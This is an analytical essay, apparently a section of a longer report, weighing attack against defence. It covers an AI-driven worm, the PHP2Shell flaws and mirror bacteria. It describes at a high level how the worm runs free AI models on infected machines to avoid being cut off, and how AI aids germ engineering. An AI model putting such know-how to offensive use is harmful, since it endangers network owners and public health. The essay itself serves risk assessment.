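A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, exploited flaws that their makers had chosen in advance, so people could stop them by fixing those flaws. In June 2026 researchers demonstrated a worm that uses AI to work out a different attack for each machine it reaches. It spread across a test network of several kinds of computer and other connected devices.

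The worm ran freely available AI models on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could cut it off and each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. This changes the cost ratio for small victims. If such a worm cost $100,000 to develop and infected 100 firms, the attacker would have spent $1,000 on each. If it infected 100,000 firms, the attacker would have spent $1 on each, which is less than any firm needs to spend to protect itself.

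But the worm relied on common weaknesses in company networks, and a firm that had dealt with those would have been harder to infect. The experiment shows what attackers could build, but it doesn't measure how far such a worm would spread on the internet, where owners would be disconnecting and cleaning their machines.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that had been in the software for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a security team used AI to help turn them into a working attack.

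That team told the maintainers, who spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before announcing anything. The secret mostly held, but attackers began trying to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the public fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Attempts to exploit the flaws became widespread soon after the fixes came out, but the known damage was limited. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network connected to the US government. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the wider situation in late October.

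Many servers still ran outdated versions when the fixes appeared, and on 23 November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a further flaw had reopened the same route. By 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims is weak evidence that it had, because early action by the large hosts probably prevented many attacks. Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

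### Going through the five checks

**How often do newcomers do lasting damage?** Most flaws never lead to a known attack. By October 2026, attackers had exploited about 1.6% of the flaws in Mosk's data that were published between January 2024 and March 2026. Victims usually recover. The starting estimate of the chance that a new capability breaks the balance should therefore be very low for both protected firms and unprotected organisations. But tens of thousands of flaws become public each year, so some costly attacks are almost certain.

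**Are the defenders naive?** AI mostly uses kinds of attack that security staff already know. The AI Security Institute still recommends familiar precautions, such as installing updates, limiting who has access and keeping good records of activity. Large software makers have people to do this. A small organisation with no security staff has not learned how to respond to any kind of intruder, and its position resembles that of the institute's undefended test network.

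PHP's maintainers had a different weakness. They had experience with bugs, but they judged which ones were harmless by how hard bugs had been to exploit in the past. AI makes those judgements out of date, and other old programs probably contain many bugs that people set aside for the same reason.

**Does the attacker depend on its victims?** A criminal gang does not depend on any one firm, and it can ruin many small ones and still make money from the rest. If large firms become harder to attack, it can also move to easier targets. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, have already made this move. According to Mosk, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Their reports help the other firms, but attackers who made the same move would harm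 them. Nobody has yet shown that attackers have done so.

The adaptive worm depends on its victims because it runs its AI on their computers, so it would weaken as people cleaned their machines. But it doesn't need any particular victim, so this dependence does little to protect a firm with an easily infected network.

**Is the new weapon the cause?** AI clearly carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, since the company has a record of it. The cause is less clear for PHP, where AI helped to make the attack work but the bugs had gone unfixed for two years. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a small team of maintainers, and Whittaker adds that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. Restricting AI would not solve that problem, and paying more maintainers would help regardless of which tools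 attackers used.

The same check applies to good news. Glasswing clearly increased the number of flaws that firms disclosed, but nobody has shown that it reduced attacks.

**Can the defenders adapt in time?** The Glasswing firms' lead is probably short. Mosk cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute that the best Chinese models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind American ones at hacking. If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a free equivalent between August and November 2026. In June GLM-5.2 was still far behind, so the delay may be longer, but defenders should not rely on that. The firms have used the time to remove thousands of flaws. Whether that was enough depends on how many of the undisclosed flaws they can fix before attackers find them.

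For everyone else, the delay in installing a fix makes up most of the time to an effective response, which was compared earlier with the time to irreversible loss. Someone who installed the PHP fix on the first day was exposed to known attackers for 4 days, and someone who updated 30 days later was exposed for 34. The owner of a forgotten server may be exposed for years.

### Who held and who lost ground

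| Defenders | Balance by December 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | Held, with more work | They disclosed and fixed far more flaws, and attacks did not clearly rise or fall |
| Firms with skilled staff but no early access, such as Hugging Face | Held after a shock | They could detect an intruder, remove it and rebuild |
| Small organisations that use a large web host | Mostly held | The host can install urgent fixes for them |
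| Organisations that run their own outdated systems | Shifted towards attackers | Attacks are becoming cheaper faster than these organisations install fixes |

The balance did not break for any of these groups. It may even have shifted in favour of the Glasswing firms, but fewer attacks would be much better evidence of that than more disclosures. A contest in which attackers have an equally good model would be a harder test of the balance.

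The conclusion is less certain for organisations without security staff, because small victims often don't notice or report an intrusion. Measurements come mainly from the strongest defenders. The evidence on the weakest is limited to news reports and laboratory demonstrations, which suggest a worse balance for them, in which attacks succeed more often or they pay someone else for protection.

Large hosts work like the refuges on Guam, because website owners with no security staff can survive there. The PHP maintainers protected many of these owners by contacting a few companies. But large hosts can protect most websites and still leave people who run their own servers exposed. If running a server became hopeless for anyone without a security team, the balance would have broken for those people, even if nearly every website stayed online.

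## Applying the checks to engineered disease and mirror bacteria

Defenders against disease have much less room for delay than defenders of software. A software maker can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines within hours, while a vaccine maker needs a separate dose for each person and somebody to inject it. People received more than 13 billion doses against COVID-19. Deaths are also permanent, whereas the owner of a ruined server can often restore it from a backup.

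An engineered disease would most likely be an altered version of an existing germ, so human immune systems would have some response to it. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and nearly every living thing might be naive to them.

### RAND's comparison of attack and defence

In August 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five differences they found between attackers and defenders:

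| | Attackers | Defenders | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Release a germ that multiplies by itself | Must develop, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine | Attack |
| Cost | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars to make a germ | Billions for vaccines, stockpiles and staff | Attack |
| Targets | Choose one germ, time and place | Must prepare everywhere for more than 1,500 known germs and any new ones | Attack |
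| Failure | Can try again | May face a catastrophe after one failure | Attack |
| Resources | Have to work in secret | Have more money, better laboratories and open science | Defence, for now |

RAND concludes that attackers now have a distinct advantage, and that cheaper biotechnology and AI may erode the only advantage defenders have. According to Turner, faster approval of vaccines, defences that work against many germs at once, and better screening of DNA orders and AI tools could shift the balance back. He also recommends developing defensive technologies before dangerous ones, which is close to Buterin's defensive acceleration.

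Counting four differences out of five doesn't show how large they are, and two of the four are weaker than they look. If a germ costs $300,000 to make and the defence costs $3 billion, the 1:10,000 ratio overstates the attacker's advantage. The first figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of reaching any victims, and the second also buys protection against natural diseases. *Biosecurity 2026*, an annotated bibliography (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has roughly a 50% chance of happening in the next 25 years, so much of the defence spending would be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked.

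Defenders can also fail to stop many infections and still contain an outbreak, because it shrinks if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

Graham and colleagues cite a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed 9 people and injured 806. The starting estimate of the chance of a deadly attack in any one year should therefore be low. But the count leaves out state weapons programmes, and fifty years is too short to show how often a very rare catastrophe happens. Most of the attackers in the count also had much poorer tools than people have now.

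### What AI adds on each side

The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a germ. In controlled trials, people with a modest scientific background did significantly better work with AI. These trials show that AI helps novices, but they don't show that a novice could carry out an attack. The weapons specialists Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in 2025 that testing and delivery were still the biggest practical obstacles, and that fears of a biological arms race between states were overstated.

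A second RAND report, from August 2026, proposes nine safeguards, including controls on the most dangerous biological data. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She is more worried about open biological tools and data than about those that drug companies keep private.

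The same abilities help defenders. In the week of the RAND report, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the drug company AstraZeneca used AI to redesign an antibody, making it 100 times as potent against virus variants that appeared during the study.

But design takes up only a small part of the time defenders need. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that scientists can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a germ's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. An instant design would have saved only a few days. Testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay, much as installation causes most of the delay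 in fixing software.

AI could speed up parts of that work too, though researchers running a trial still have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill. Governments can also slow the work. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects, saying that these vaccines fail to protect against infections of the upper airways.

### Protection before anyone knows the germ

Governments and vaccine developers have set themselves a target of 100 days for the next pandemic vaccine. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the disease spreads. Suppose 100 people are infected when the work begins:

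| Cases double every | Cases after 100 days | Cases after 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | About 100 million | Most of the world |
| 10 days | About 100,000 | Most of the world |
| 20 days | About 3,200 | About 8 million |

A real epidemic slows as people change their behaviour and become immune, but the early growth matters most here. At the fastest rate, even a vaccine ready in 100 days comes too late for 100 million people. Slowing the spread to one doubling every 20 days would protect far more people than finishing the vaccine a few weeks sooner.

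Some ways of slowing an outbreak work even against germs that nobody has identified. Filters and well-fitting respirators remove particles of any kind from the air, and ultraviolet light and disinfectants destroy many kinds of germ. Suppose each patient would infect three other people. Cleaner air that prevents half of those infections brings the number down to 1.5, and respirators that prevent 40% of the rest bring it down to 0.9. The outbreak then shrinks, although neither measure would be enough alone.

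These defences have to be in place before an outbreak, because factories can't make respirators for everyone in the first week. They also do little against germs spread by food or insects, which an attacker might choose. They are still the best way to prepare for 1,500 germs at once. They also reduce ordinary infections, so the people who pay for them benefit every winter.

Early warning makes all of this more useful. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) include better disease surveillance among their priorities, along with AI agents that work on biosecurity.

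### Why mirror bacteria might escape their enemies

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Such a bacterium could exist only if people made it, because far too many molecules would have to change at once for an ordinary bacterium to evolve into one.

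In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarises their case in *Science*, and a technical report of about 300 pages gives the details. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger, and some had hoped to create them. The group judged that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

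The first concern about mirror bacteria is that they may evade the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. A reversed molecule may not fit the receptors that should detect it. Later steps could also fail. Immune cells normally cut a germ's proteins into pieces and display them to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

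Bacteria often get into the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If the immune system couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might be able to infect people without any special ability to do so. The same could be true of plants and many other animals, although scientists know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates.

Outside the body, viruses and predators limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria. The viruses that infect bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Deepa Agashe, one of the scientists behind the warning, expects that predators would not control them either. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that even if a single-celled predator swallowed a mirror bacterium, the predator's enzymes probably couldn't digest its proteins.

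### Food, growth and the defences that remain

Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria could find enough nutrients to grow in many natural environments and inside many hosts. Most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them, but the scientists say that some nutrients have no handedness, and that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. This is a good answer to the claim that mirror bacteria could not grow at all, but a weaker answer to the claim that they would compete badly, and the scientists accept that a poorer diet would be a disadvantage.

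Slow growth in mirror bacteria would not necessarily protect the defenders, because a population's size depends on growth minus losses. If an ordinary soil bacterium doubles every day, but viruses and predators kill half of the population every day, its numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that doubles only every ten days but has no losses multiplies a thousandfold in 100 days. In reality, drought and starvation would kill some mirror bacteria too, and faster-growing rivals would eat much of the food they share. Nobody knows whether these limits would outweigh the advantage of losing fewer bacteria to viruses and predators.

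Skin, stomach acid and the corrosive chemicals that immune cells release don't depend on handedness either, so they should harm or block mirror bacteria. But children born without two main types of immune cell have all these defences and, without treatment, usually die of infections in early childhood. The comparison isn't exact, because the germs that kill those children are often well adapted to living in people, and mirror bacteria would not be.

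The evidence is strongest on single steps, such as the failure of viruses to infect a mirror cell, and weakest on whether mirror bacteria would spread through whole ecosystems. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. Researchers can safely test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but the decisive experiment would require actual mirror bacteria.

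### An invader that nothing eats

Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators, and say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Their argument is an extreme version of enemy release. Invasive plants usually pick up new enemies after they arrive, because local insects can digest foreign leaves, but mirror bacteria might not pick up any for a very long time.

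The comparison with invasive species is also somewhat reassuring, because most introduced species never establish themselves, and escaping from enemies is a poor predictor of which ones do. But the 0.6% chance that an established introduced species wipes out a native one is no use here, because it comes from plants and animals that other species could eat or infect.

If the scientists are right, the other checks would also give us little protection against mirror bacteria. A germ that lives on one host species runs short of victims as it kills them, and the myxoma virus became milder partly because dead rabbits spread it poorly. A mirror bacterium that could live in soil and in many hosts would not have that limit. A chytrid fungus that infects amphibians is a somewhat similar natural example. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct.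 The fungus survives in species that tolerate it, so it remains after the vulnerable frogs have gone, much as the snakes on Guam survived by eating lizards.

People would have refuges, because filters and disinfectants work regardless of the bacteria's handedness, but crops and forests can't be kept behind filters. Wild species would be safe only where the bacteria grew poorly, much as some Hawaiian birds survive where it is too cool for malaria. The technical report warns that losing species that many others depend on could cause further ecological damage.

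Medicines could protect some people, and mirror-image antibiotics or resistant crops might help in some places, but treating the whole living world would be difficult. According to the technical report, which Hanks quotes, releasing mirror viruses could reduce the bacteria's peak numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

Ordinary microbes might eventually evolve to eat mirror bacteria, which would be a large, untouched supply of food, and some microbes can already use a few mirror-image molecules. But the mirror bacteria would be evolving too, and trees and large animals have such long generations that many species could disappear before they adapted, as the American chestnut nearly did.

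### What scientists and governments have decided

The best time to stop mirror bacteria is therefore before anyone makes them. Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody do research aimed at creating them and that funders refuse to pay for it. They want work on single mirror molecules to continue, because these may make long-lasting medicines. Chemists can produce such molecules without mirror bacteria, so a ban on making the bacteria would sacrifice little. The general argument that restrictions are brittle is weaker here than for AI, because mirror bacteria do not yet exist and have few uses people would miss.

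Scientists, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In an article for Think Global Health, some of the statement's organisers argue that self-restraint by scientists is not enough and call for lasting policy. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that preventing it is still difficult, partly because scientists have to decide where useful research on mirror molecules should stop.

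In July, the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work; the government says such a ban would need further legislation. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, though the White House will set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

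No government had passed a law against mirror life by September, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules for dangerous research, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would be most useful while escaped mirror life was still confined to one place.

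The scientists made their estimate of at least a decade in 2024, before AI's latest advances in biology. If it is right, governments have until at least the end of 2034 to extend the ban to private laboratories and other countries. If AI halved the remaining time, they would have about four years instead of eight.
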